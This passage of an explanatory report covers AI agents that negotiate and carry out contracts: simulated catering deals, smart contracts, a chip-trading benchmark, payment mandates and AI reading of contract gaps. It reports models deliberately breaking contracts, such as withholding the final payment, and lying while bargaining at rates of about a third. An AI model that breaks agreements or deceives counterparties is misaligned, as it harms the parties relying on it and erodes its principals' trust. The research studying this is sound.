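Here S₁ is the probability that the contract is still unbroken after the first delivery if both parties follow a plan designed to keep it, S₂ is the same probability after the second delivery, and so on. For a contract with five deliveries, if S₁ and S₂ are 100 per cent, S₃ and S₄ are 90 per cent, and S₅ is 80 per cent, the score is 1 − (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/5, or 92 per cent.

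So the score measures how reliably careful parties could keep the contract, not how many situations the text covers. A contract that never mentions shortages can score 100 per cent if it promises so little food that a shortage never matters. A contract that promises to deliver "a reasonable amount" would get no score, because the translating model leaves unclear terms blank and the software cannot evaluate a contract with blanks.

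### Four contingency clauses

ContractSim recognises four types of contingency clause. In one contract that the researchers generated for the second half of the study, the caterer delivers two of each dish every production week, at $10 for a pizza, $5 for a pasta and $3 for a soup. The customer pays $180 in six instalments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. The table shows how each type of clause would work on its own if the caterer were one pizza short in week 4.

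| Clause | What it does | Result of the missing pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Lets the caterer replace some dishes with others of equal value | The caterer delivers two extra pastas instead |
| Rollover | Adds the shortfall to the next delivery | The caterer owes three pizzas in week 6 |
| Payment deduction | Lets the customer subtract the price of the missing food from the next payment | The customer pays $2 in week 5 instead of $12 |
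| Grim trigger | Lets one side stop performing for good after the other's breach | The customer stops paying |

Clauses that each look sensible can combine badly. The generated contract contains all four, and it makes any deduction final. A caterer who delivers the missing pizza two weeks late therefore never gets the $10 back.

A payment deduction on its own can be worse for the customer, because it cannot exceed the next instalment and the caterer does not have to make up the missing food. If the caterer delivered in full in weeks 6 and 10 but delivered nothing in week 8, it would still comply with the contract and lose only the $1 due in week 9, while the customer would go without food priced at $36. When the researchers added only a payment-deduction clause to 30 contracts, 9 became worse than no deal for at least one side. An AI drafter that adds standard contingency clauses should therefore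 check them against the payment schedule.

### What the agents wrote

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, including against themselves, in six versions of the game. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The agents never included a contingency clause unless the researchers prompted them.

Their contracts still averaged 93.8 per cent for completeness, because most promised amounts that the caterer could usually deliver. But about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal, mainly in the uncertain settings. All nine pairings produced contracts that on average benefited both sides in the four versions with little or no uncertainty, but only three did so in the version with high uncertainty and low margins.

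Sajja and Zimmermann compared the agents with a simple bargaining program that starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. The program found contracts that benefited both sides even under high uncertainty, and it generally beat the language models. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers plotted its best contracts from many runs but used the average of three runs for each pair of agents. It still shows that negotiators could reach good deals while keeping their information private.

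The researchers also told the agents to consider contingency clauses. The agents wrote some, but the clauses barely made the contracts more complete or more likely to be kept. This is surprising, because the theory predicts that such clauses help. It may be because the instruction warned the agents about default by the other side. A clause written with that in mind, such as a grim trigger, punishes a shortfall without making one less likely.

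Another instruction, which told the agents to accept only contracts they expected to leave them better off, had no significant effect. This suggests that the agents accepted bad deals because they could not work out what a contract was worth, rather than because they did not care. Such an agent could not reliably judge whether to leave a term open either, since that decision depends on the same kind of estimate.

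### Oversight or strategic vagueness

The agents were probably not being strategically vague when they left out contingency clauses. Both sides stood to gain from a well-designed clause, and the agents added clauses as soon as somebody suggested it, much like the amateurs in Yang and Nyarko's experiment. A negotiator who had left them out on purpose would have had a reason to resist the suggestion.

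The agents may have left out contingencies because they were working through a list, rather than by oversight. Their instructions named prices, deliveries and payments as the matters to negotiate and did not mention contingencies. A company that gives its AI negotiator a checklist could likewise get a contract that covers every item on the list and nothing else.

The study did not test strategic vagueness. Sajja and Zimmermann told the agents to reject any contract that left a price, quantity or payment unspecified, so that badly under-specified contracts would not cause later failures. The agents also had few of the usual reasons to leave a term open. They had no voters to satisfy and no court to interpret a vague word, and they could not return to the question when they knew more.

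A test of strategic vagueness would need principals whose demands conflict on one term. For example, the upstream state's agent could have orders never to accept equal volumes in the drought clause, and the downstream state's agent never to accept equal percentages. Requiring an explicit clause would end the talks, but both agents could sign a treaty that says "equally". In a second group of negotiations, the orders would be compatible. An agent that writes "equally" only when the orders conflict is using ambiguity strategically, while one that writes it in both groups is being careless. The experiment should then simulate a drought to see whether the treaty survives.

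An agent would also have to know that its principal wants the term left open. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests this is difficult. Employees had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded books on their behalf. The agent's ranking of the books matched the person's own on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic thought this was surprisingly good for such a short chat, but also found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A government's reasons for avoiding a drought formula are harder to explain in a short briefing, and officials may not want to write them down.

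### Whether the agents kept their contracts

In the second half of the study, Sajja and Zimmermann had the models carry out 180 generated contracts that the models had not negotiated themselves. Their partners were programs, including cooperative ones that kept the contract unless the model broke it first. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first with a cooperative partner.

| Model | As customer | As caterer |
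|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Cooperative program | 0% | 3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until the caterer had delivered everything, then withheld the last payment. Caterers sometimes broke a contract through bad luck or poor planning, but the cooperative program's 3 per cent breach rate shows that this was usually avoidable. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and 56 per cent of the caterers' were deliberate.

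The difficulty of the contracts does not explain these results. The agents broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95 per cent chance of keeping them as when the chance was 55 per cent. More contingency clauses made no clear difference either.

The payment schedule probably mattered more. In one game, Claude Opus 5 played a caterer and made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. In the $180 contract described above, the customer has paid $173 by week 7. The caterer will receive only $7 for the two remaining deliveries, which would cost it about $48 at average prices even if every order arrived in full. Early payments help a caterer who starts with little cash, but they also give it a reason to stop delivering. The schedule is already explicit, so clearer wording would not have solved the problem.

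The rate of first breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, when agents were told not to break the contract unilaterally or that a breach might lose them future contracts. But the agents also earned less. With both instructions in place, customers earned roughly as much as the cooperative program, while caterers earned substantially less than it did, perhaps because they bought too many ingredients as a precaution.

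In the first set of results, the models were told to maximise their own payoff in a game with no enforcement and a known last week. Economists would expect a selfish player to keep the final payment under those conditions, so it would be unfair to conclude that the models are dishonest. The results do show that an AI agent does not treat a contract as binding by default, so a principal who wants it to honour contracts has to tell it to. The principal may prefer not to, since GPT-5.6 Sol ended the game with an average of 366 for the customer, compared with 344 for the cooperative program, because it broke contracts.

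### What this means for open terms

An order not to break the contract gives an agent much more guidance if the contract says "$6 in week 11" than if it says "equitably". Under ContractSim's standard, a compliant party does whatever is best for itself among the policies the contract permits. If the contract fixes every delivery and payment, such a party has little room to take unfair advantage. But if any cut between 10 and 20 per cent counted as equitable in the river treaty, an upstream agent that met this standard would always cut 10 per cent, and it could truthfully report that it had complied.

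Open terms require good faith, meaning that each party considers the other's interests when choosing between permitted readings. Sajja and Zimmermann suggest that where a contract leaves more freedom, the two sides' behaviour could be worked out jointly as a bargaining solution, which is a rule for dividing the gains. Along these lines, a principal could, for example, instruct its agent to choose the cut that both states would have been most likely to accept in advance. The experiment does not show whether agents would follow such an instruction.

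The prospect of future business can also discourage breaches. Sajja and Zimmermann prove that if two parties may go on making contracts with each other, it pays a party to keep each one as long as

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

R is what the party earns from a contract that both sides keep, T is what it earns by breaking a contract that the other side keeps, and P is what it earns once neither side cooperates. δ is the weight it gives to the next contract relative to the present one, which could be the chance that there will be another. If R is 10, T is 16 and P is 0, the party should keep the contract if the chance of another is at least 38 per cent.

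The proof assumes that the other side notices every breach, which is reasonable for a missed payment but not for a vague duty. If the other side recognises only one breach in four, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 71 per cent. Vague terms are therefore safer between agents whose principals are almost certain to deal with each other again than in one-off deals between strangers.

Another safeguard would be for each side to learn, before signing, how the other's agent plans to behave. This is more realistic for AI agents than for people, because a company might be able to simulate the other side's agent. A side that foresaw cheating could refuse to sign, but Sajja and Zimmermann point out that this deters only breaches that would leave the victim worse off than having no contract. A caterer who expects to earn $10 from a contract, and knows that the customer will withhold $6 of it, will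 still sign for the remaining $4. Stretching an open term usually causes a limited loss of this kind.

Agents could also be too quick to retaliate. When their partner never performed, the models stopped performing too in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the relevant games. That is sensible when the partner has plainly failed to pay or deliver. With an open term, however, an agent could mistake an honest difference of interpretation for a breach. If the upstream state cuts its withdrawals by 12 per cent and the downstream state's agent expected 20, the agent might suspend its own obligations. Principals should therefore require their agents to ask for an explanation before retaliating, which the catering game did not allow.

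Asking helps only if the answers are honest. Zhu and colleagues found that models lied while bargaining at rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models from xAI lied much less. A bluff about the highest price a buyer will pay does limited damage when the contract settles everything at once. Lying is more serious if the parties have postponed a question until they know more, because each side may then depend on what the other reports. Two states that leave their drought formula open should at least agree to use the same public flow gauge, so that neither has to rely on figures from the other's agent.

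## Carrying out an agreement by code or by a model that reads it

An executable contract can keep agents from breaking their agreements, as many did in the catering game, because a program checks the conditions and moves the money or goods itself. Grimmelmann's *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019) gives the simple example of a vending machine that releases the sweets in row C4 once the buyer has inserted $1.50. People usually call such a program a smart contract if it runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy so that no party can change it alone. Parties can also keep their agreement in ordinary language and have an AI model read it whenever somebody needs to know what it requires.

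### From a promise to a program

Suppose that a mill promises to deliver 500 sacks of flour to a bakery by 1 June for $10,000. Turning this promise into an executable contract takes several steps:

1. The parties split the promise into conditions and actions. If the flour arrives on time, the mill gets the money. If it doesn't, the bakery gets the money back.
2. They define each condition as data. "Arrives" might mean that the bakery's scanner has logged 500 sacks, and "on time" that it logged the last one before midnight on 1 June.
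3. They choose who or what will report the facts to the program. Programmers call this source an oracle. It can be a trusted person, an automatic data feed or a group of people who vote.
4. They write an action for every possible result, including a delivery of 480 sacks and a broken scanner.
5. The bakery deposits $10,000 in an account that the program controls.
6. Both sides check and approve the code, and the program starts to run.

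Without the deposit, the program could report that the mill had earned its money but could not pay it.

Longer contracts need many more rules. Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* describes a car lease in which the customer's and owner's programs agree on terms, and the car accepts the customer's digital key once the payment arrives. If the customer misses a payment, the contract can cancel that key or activate one for the bank. Somebody also has to remember to add a rule against disabling the car while it is on a motorway.

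### When "reasonable delay" becomes a number

Now suppose that the written contract between the mill and the bakery excuses "reasonable delay". The program cannot apply this phrase, so the parties replace it with a limit of five days. The new rule will sometimes give a different result from the old one:

| What happens | Under "reasonable delay" | Under a five-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| The flour is three days late because the mill served a better-paying customer first, and the bakery has to close | Probably a breach | The mill gets $10,000 |
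| The flour is eight days late because a flood closed the only road, but the bakery has plenty in stock | Probably excused | The mill gets nothing |

The parties could add an exception for floods, but the program would then need an oracle for road closures, and the exception would not cover a strike. They could also replace the limit with a deduction of $200 for each day of delay, which would cost the mill $600 in the first case and $1,600 in the second. This avoids a jump from full payment to none, but the mill still loses more for the flood than for choosing to put another customer first.

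A number can also change how the mill behaves, since a five-day limit lets it plan to deliver on 6 June every time. The vague term does not allow this, because a delay planned for profit is hardly reasonable. For cheap, routine deliveries, the certainty of a number may still be worth more than a fair result in the occasional odd case.

The parties can also keep the vague term and have the program hold the money until a named person decides whether the delay was reasonable. This automates only the payment, so they still need someone they both trust to judge the delay.

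### What rigid contracts prevent

In the mid-2010s, some supporters of smart contracts expected them to replace contract law. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objected that people use contracts in ways that automatic execution would prevent. For example, some couples sign agreements with a financial penalty for infidelity. Many courts refuse to enforce such terms, but the terms still let the spouses express what they expect of each other.

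Businesses also leave terms vague to protect a relationship. Levy cites interviews from the 1960s in which the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that experienced businessmen often planned their deals loosely. Insisting on a detailed plan for an unlikely event suggested a lack of trust and could delay or lose a sale.

Even when a term is clear, people may choose not to enforce it. Suppose the upstream state in the river treaty takes 2 per cent more than its quota during a harvest week. The downstream government could overlook this and ask for a favour the following year. An executable contract that controlled the sluice gates would close them automatically.

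Not all of these practices deserve protection. Levy points out that an employer may include a non-compete clause it knows is invalid, because employees who don't know the law will obey it. Automatic execution could also help people who cannot afford to sue. But it can hurt people who depend on some delay before enforcement, such as borrowers whose lenders remotely disable their cars as soon as they fall behind on payments. Levy also accepts that companies probably negotiate more carefully now than they did in the 1960s.

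Sklaroff made a related argument about cost. Suppose a supplier sends poor goods and, as compensation, offers the customer an extra 60 days to pay. With an ordinary contract, the two can agree on this by phone. With a smart contract on a public blockchain, they have to write a new contract unless they included the extension as an option from the start. Vague terms are also a problem there, because the computers that run the contract must all reach the same result from the same input, and they could not be relied on to do so for a phrase like "commercially reasonable".

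Even companies that promote smart contracts have avoided them when their obligations were hard to define. Sklaroff describes a dispute over an ordinary contract between Ripple and R3, which both develop blockchain products. R3 had promised to help Ripple and to negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership, and in return it received an option to buy 5 billion of Ripple's digital tokens at $0.0085 each. When the price reached about $0.20, R3 could have paid $42.5 million for tokens worth about $1 billion. Ripple argued that R3 had not done its part, and the companies sued each other. A smart contract could have delivered the tokens automatically, but it could not have checked whether R3 was negotiating in good faith.

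Electronic data interchange (EDI), an older technology, suggests that automated contracts need not be so rigid. Companies have used it since the 1970s to let their computers exchange orders and other business documents, and by the early 1990s, 15,000 companies in thirty countries were using it. Legal commentators later found that no contract formed this way had led to a lawsuit in about four decades. Some credited the precision of the code. Sklaroff instead credits the relationships between the companies, which usually trusted each other already, had invested in a shared system and could change it easily. Nobody compared these companies with similar ones that did not use EDI, so it is hard to say which explanation is right.

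Code can therefore require precise terms without making them permanent. The two river states could run their drought rule on a system that lets their water ministries amend the rule if both approve. They would still have to choose a number for the drought cut, but they could correct it after a bad year.

### The DAO and the ambiguity of code

Supporters of smart contracts often claimed that code, unlike ordinary language, has only one meaning. Grimmelmann replies that a program has a meaning only because people have agreed on how computers should run it. In version 2.7.15 of the programming language Python, for example, 3/2 gives 1, while in version 3.7.1 it gives 1.5. If a program divided a shortage of 3 units between two states, the older version would assign 1 unit to each and leave the third unassigned.

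On a blockchain, users can also change the rules under which existing contracts run. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that operated through a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Investors were to vote on which projects to fund. The fund's written terms referred readers to the code and ruled out any obligations or guarantees beyond it.

An unidentified user then found a bug in the code and moved about $60 million in Ether, Ethereum's currency, to a contract that only that user controlled. The investors had obviously not meant to allow this, but if the code was the whole agreement, the user had arguably done nothing wrong. A large majority of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the shared record that returned the money. A minority refused because they thought the change defeated the purpose of a smart contract, and continued with the old record under the name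 Ethereum Classic.

The split also made the written terms ambiguous. They located the fund's code on "the Ethereum blockchain", which was clear at the time but could now mean either of two blockchains. Investors got their money back on only one of them.

The parties to an executable contract should agree on who can stop the program and what should happen if it does something nobody intended. This brings back some of the human judgement that smart contracts were supposed to remove. Relying on a court to settle whatever the parties leave out is also risky, because Klass, a contract law scholar, notes that experts disagree about whether using a smart contract always creates a legal contract.

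Grimmelmann still thinks code can be useful. Once people have settled on a version of the programming language, a program is usually much more definite than a written clause, and writing it forces the parties to work out what they want. If they left a term open because they disagree about it, having to code it will restart the argument.

### An experiment with compiled and conversational contracts

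A language model can apply a promise without first turning it into code. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a game called CT-Bench.

Two AI players start in one corner of a board of 16 coloured tiles and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a tile, a player gives up one chip of that tile's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue chips, and both have 2 green ones. Players score only if they reach the goal, when they get 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip. The shortest route takes six moves, which leaves 10 chips and a score of 70.

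In the main version of the game, players can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's moves, but they cannot swap chips directly. Players can break these promises, so one who has already received help may refuse to return it.

The researchers let the players negotiate a binding contract before the game, with up to eight turns of discussion about who would pay for which tiles. They then handled the result in one of two ways:

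- **Compiled contract:** A judge model turned the deal into structured data that listed the giver, the receiver and the colour of the chip for each tile. Both players had to approve the list. Software then transferred a chip whenever a player moved to a listed tile, and a giver who had no suitable chip left scored zero.
- **Natural-language contract:** The deal stayed in the form of a conversation. On each later turn, the judge model reread the whole conversation and decided whether it covered the proposed move. If it did, the software transferred the chip.

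GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models played against copies of themselves, with instructions to care only about their own score. On 20 of the boards, neither player could reach the goal without two chips from the other. Without a contract, both players finished in 61 per cent of these games. Compiled contracts raised this to 79 per cent, but natural-language contracts lowered it to 46 per cent.

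The contracts themselves covered about the same number of tiles. What differed was how much the players traded afterwards:

| | Compiled | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which both players finished | 79% | 46% |
| Tiles covered by the contract, per game | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Further deals proposed, per game | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further deals accepted, per game | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | 74% | 94% |

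The two players needed four chips from each other in total, so a typical contract left them more than one chip short. With a natural-language contract, they made half as many further deals. Wyse and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the players relied too heavily on the contract and thought they no longer needed to trade.

The judge model does not seem to have caused the problem. Only 3 of its 1,155 approvals of moves under natural-language contracts were wrong, each because it confused a tile with a nearby one. The check covered only approved moves, so it would not have revealed wrongful refusals.

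Ordinary language may not have caused it either. Players with a compiled contract had to approve a short list, while players with a natural-language contract had only a long conversation full of rejected offers. The list made a missing tile easier to notice. A fairer comparison would ask the natural-language players to approve a plain-English summary.

### When a binding contract helped

The averages conceal large differences between models. The next table shows the average score per player on the same 20 boards for three of them:

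| Model | No contract | Natural language | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 5.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 broke only about 1 per cent of its promises across all the boards. Its players already cooperated almost perfectly, so a contract could only hinder them. Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent of its promises, and even a natural-language contract helped it greatly. Against Qwen-3-30B, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 or 3.2 without a contract, depending on who moved first, and 54.0 or 48.5 with a compiled contract.

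The effect of compiled contracts also depended on bargaining power. On another 40 boards, one player could reach the goal alone but the other needed help. Compiled contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The researchers also tried a compiled contract in which players shared points instead of paying for tiles. On 39 per cent of these boards, only one player was promised any points for the other's success, and precise code can carry out one-sided terms like these as reliably as fair ones.

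CT-Bench compared two ways of recording explicit terms, so it does not show whether parties should leave terms open. Both kinds of contract specified particular tiles, and no player left a term unclear on purpose. The world was also small and predictable, since both players could see the whole board and the colours never changed. The models were weaker than the best available in late 2026, and all except GPT-4.1 played only once on each board with each type of contract.

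Wyse and colleagues caution that precise contracts "may not perform as well in more volatile environments", where nobody can foresee every outcome. A follow-up experiment could change the colours of some tiles after the players sign. If a red tile turned blue, a promise compiled into code to pay a red chip for it would become useless. A judge model could still apply a promise such as "I will help if you get stuck", although the players might argue about what counts as stuck.

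### What payment protocols let an agent agree to

Commercial systems already give agents some freedom within explicit limits. AP2, the payment specification mentioned earlier, records a user's permission in signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the items and the details of the purchase, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Either kind can be open, meaning it contains the user's limits and goals before anyone has chosen a specific purchase, or closed, meaning it covers the exact purchase. Earlier versions of the documentation used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

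If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it themselves. If not, the process works like this:

1. The user approves a set of limits in advance, in the form of open mandates.
2. The shopping agent finds a purchase that meets the limits and approves closed mandates on the user's behalf.
3. The parties responsible for checking the transaction receive the closed mandates.
4. The merchant's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

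An open mandate is not vague. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $120 on running shoes from either of two shops before Friday. Code can check each of these limits, and only the choice of shoes remains open. The closed mandate settles that choice before any money moves. The river states could handle their drought clause the same way, letting their agents choose any cut between 15 and 25 per cent but requiring both to sign an exact figure before anyone adjusts the sluice gates.

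UCP, a protocol for online commerce that can carry AP2 mandates, also protects the exact terms of a purchase. The merchant signs the checkout, and the platform acting for the buyer then signs a mandate that contains the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. Software puts the data in a standard format before signing, so that differences in layout don't make identical terms look different. If somebody later changes the price, the signatures no longer match the text. The same method would have exposed the sentence that a mediator added by hand to the Darfur ceasefire, because the rebels' signature would not have matched the new version.

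A valid signature shows what the parties approved, but not whether the agent chose well. Shoes that meet every limit in the mandate may still be uncomfortable. If the merchant promised delivery "within a reasonable time" and the shoes arrive a week later than expected, somebody has to decide whether the delay was reasonable.

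## How AI interpretation changes what silence in a contract means

A court that finds a gap in a written contract can supply the missing term, whereas a program that reaches a situation nobody coded for can only stop or do something its users never intended. Parties who leave a gap in a contract on purpose therefore have to consider what term a court would supply, and language models are making that easier to predict.

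### What courts do when a contract is silent

Common-law judges traditionally refused to enforce an agreement that lacked an important term. In 1916, for example, a New York court held that a promise to pay an employee a "fair share" of the profits was too indefinite to enforce. American law on the sale of goods now lets courts supply a reasonable price, delivery date or payment schedule.

Judges often infer a missing term from the rest of the deal. In *The Moorcock*, an English case of 1889, a wharf owner had rented out a berth without promising that it was safe for a ship. The court inferred a duty to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, because the deal would not have worked without one. Under a later English test, judges consider whether both parties would have replied "Oh, of course!" if a bystander had suggested the term during the negotiations.

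Sometimes the deal contains too few clues to fill in a missing term. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a lease that omits the rent, where similar properties rent for $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A court that tries to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to might choose $4,000. If the landlord drafted the lease and could easily have included the rent, a court might instead choose $3,000 to encourage landlords to write clearer leases.

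### Gaps left by a known disagreement

Neither figure suits a landlord and tenant who argued about the rent, failed to agree and signed anyway. Ben-Shahar argues that if they can predict a court will choose $4,000, signing a lease that doesn't state the rent is the same as agreeing to $4,000. Each loses the veto they meant to keep. But if the court refuses to enforce the lease, either party can back out of everything else they agreed on.

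Ben-Shahar would solve this by making whoever sues accept the missing term that most favours the other side, within reason. The tenant could enforce the lease only at $5,000 a month, and the landlord only at $3,000. The party being sued would have little reason to object, because it would get the rent it wanted. Some courts have done something similar. In the land sale described earlier, the parties never settled which 16 acres the buyer would get, and the seller backed out. The court enforced the sale but let the seller choose the parcel.

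The rule works less well when one side does not need to sue. Suppose the river treaty's drought clause requires both sides to cut their water use "equally". Upstream reads this as equal volumes (14 million cubic metres each), and Downstream reads it as equal percentages (20 million for Upstream and 8 million for Downstream). Downstream could go to a tribunal and make Upstream cut 14 million on Upstream's own reading, which is better than nothing. Upstream would never have to sue on Downstream's reading, because it can keep taking the water.

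The contracts scholar Robert Scott would leave agreements of this kind unenforced, because the parties may prefer to rely on fairness and reciprocity. Ben-Shahar replies that the rule is for cases where informal talks have already failed. Under either approach, the court first has to find out whether the parties disagreed about the missing term, took it for granted or never thought about it.

### Recovering hidden terms from real contracts

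In the experiment mentioned earlier, Arbel and Hoffman took three contracts from court files, removed an agreed clause from each and wrote a dispute that the clause would have settled. They then asked 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models to choose the most likely outcome from four options. Each model took the test 20 times.

In one contract, between the rapper Polo G and a booking agency, the hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if a show did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. In the invented dispute, the artist cancelled after a fall. Only 32 per cent of lay readers saw that the agency would still get its full commission, compared with more than 90 per cent for the leading models.

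One of the other two contracts was a law firm's fee agreement with an injured worker, who settled the claim without telling the firm. The other was a supply contract between a bottle maker and a tea company, which refused to pay for 110,000 bottles made in response to its forecast. Across all three contracts, models scored an average of 88 per cent, lawyers 59 per cent and lay readers 55 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

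Arbel and Hoffman then changed what the models could read:

| What the models read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The contract without the hidden clause | 88% |
| Only the contract's title | 68% |
| A version rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models evidently used the text, since changing or removing it made them less accurate. But their answers also depended heavily on what such contracts usually contain. For the fee agreement and the bottle contract, they were just as accurate without the text. The text made a large difference only for the artist's contract, where another section stated that cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". When the parties have really left a gap, the rest of the contract would seldom indicate the missing term so clearly.

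The models were also better at predicting who would win than at working out the details of the hidden clauses. A second question asked about the limits of each clause, such as when the agency would lose its commission. Models answered both questions correctly 54 per cent of the time, and people about 26 per cent. The bottle maker, for example, could charge the tea company either the current market price or the cost of materials and storage. The models correctly predicted in 84 runs that the tea company had to pay, but they never identified the right price in those runs, and in 81 of them they chose the contract price listed in section 1.

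### Unusual terms and shared mistakes

Three contracts are too few to show how well the method works in general, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts from American securities filings, mostly from 2026. The six models recovered the hidden clause 87 per cent of the time. They did best on standard documents such as promissory notes, at 98 per cent, and worst on promises to cover another party's losses, at 61 per cent.

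A model sorted the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. Accuracy was 93.6 per cent for clauses that followed the rule and 59.8 per cent for those that departed from it. The sorting was rough, but the gap is large, so a party who negotiates an unusual term and forgets to write it down runs a much greater risk that an AI interpreter will replace it with the standard one.

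The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All six missed the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a standard rule. One such clause let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner. If the models had made their mistakes independently, each on 13 per cent of contracts, the chance of all six missing even one of the 119 would have been below one in a thousand. The average correlation between their errors was 0.54. Agreement from a second model is therefore much weaker confirmation than agreement from an independent source would be.

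In a further test, models answered yes-or-no questions about who should win disputes under 145 other contracts. On the disputes they found hardest, reading the contract raised their accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

### What the critics found

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that AI interpretation is unreliable and that nobody has shown it measures what a contract means. They reran an example from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work about the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement, which measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted.

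The model in the original example favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but its successor favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. The wording of the answer also affected the result. In a sentence about "the filing", the newer model was twice as likely to write "first" as "second", but in a sentence about "the date of the filing", it was five times as likely to write "second". When the question was a choice between A and B, GPT-3.5 chose A about 91 per cent of the time, whichever date A stood for.

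Another example is an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT, which answered yes. GPT-3.5 answered no when Grimmelmann and colleagues asked it the same questions. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, got a qualified yes from a small open model, but the answer became no when they added a neutral follow-up, "If not, what would you call it?" This was a demonstration on one model, and they don't estimate how often such reversals happen.

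The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested this sensitivity more systematically by asking models five legal questions, each phrased 2,000 ways. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from the results that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3 per cent of phrasings for two questions, at most 9 per cent for a third, and roughly 30 to 50 per cent for the other two. They point out that people disagree too. In another part of Choi's study, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the human average, and GPT-4.1's was about 20.

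*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgments with a federal appeals court's on whether the legal text in eight cases was ambiguous. The model and the court disagreed in four. Eight cases is a very small sample, and the disagreements don't show which side was wrong.

Most of these results come from models that were already old by late 2026. Arbel and Hoffman used newer models and shuffled the answer options, so a preference for option A could not explain their main result. But wording still affected the answers. In their test on 145 contracts, they asked the models separately whether each party should win, and the two answers were inconsistent about 15 per cent of the time.

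### How far hidden terms answer the critics

Grimmelmann and colleagues argued that no experiment could show whether an AI interpretation was correct, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning of a text. The hidden-term test largely overcomes this objection for terms the parties agreed on, because the researchers know what the parties wrote and can count how often a model recovers it.

It does not answer the objection for terms the parties never agreed on. Suppose two states agree that Upstream will cut its withdrawals by 15 per cent in a drought and Downstream will pay $30 million a year in return. If a researcher hides the 15 per cent, the payment still gives a clue to its size. If the states never agreed on a cut, the treaty contains no clue, because they never set a payment to match one. A model asked for the missing figure may still suggest 15 per cent, since many similar treaties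 contain one, and its answer would look as confident as it did in the first case.

Arbel and Hoffman accept this limit and acknowledge that gaps that reach court may more often come from such disagreements or from events nobody foresaw. A judge therefore cannot use the 88 per cent accuracy on hidden clauses to predict how reliable a model will be in a real dispute.

A better test for deliberate gaps would mix two groups of contracts. In one, researchers would hide an agreed term. In the other, drafts and emails would show that the parties had tried to settle the term and failed. The models could answer "the parties did not agree on this". A model that could not tell the groups apart might still be a useful source of standard terms, but it should not decide what the parties intended.

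### Naming the model in the contract

If courts start to accept model predictions as evidence, each side will look for a model and a prompt that support its case. Parties can try to prevent this with a choice-of-model clause, which sets the procedure before anyone knows what the dispute will be. Arbel and Hoffman compare it to existing clauses that choose a country's law, an industry's technical definitions or a particular dictionary. They warn that some courts might not accept such a clause.

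The clause has to name more than a model. For the river treaty, it would also need to specify:

- the version of the model, and what happens if the developer withdraws it
- the documents the model may read, and whether it can search the web
- the wording of the question, or a rule for producing several neutral wordings
- how to combine the answers, and what to do if they conflict
- which terms the model may not decide

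The model version matters because successive models gave opposite answers in the Famiglio example. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that a clause naming a model without a version should cover later versions too, as contracts that refer to an industry standard often do. The parties would then be accepting predictions they cannot yet see. They could specify a version instead, but it may become unavailable, as the model in the original Famiglio example has. Waldon and colleagues recommend open models partly because both sides can rerun them under the same conditions. States signing a thirty-year treaty could each keep a copy of the model.

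The list of excluded terms is the most important part of the clause for parties who are vague on purpose. Arbel and Hoffman's sample clause sends any dispute over an "omitted or ambiguous term" to the named model first. That would include a dispute over "equally", which the river states chose because it has two readings. Parties can exclude particular kinds of gap, but if they copy the sample without an exclusion, they would send the model the argument they left unresolved.

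### Testing a draft's silences before signing

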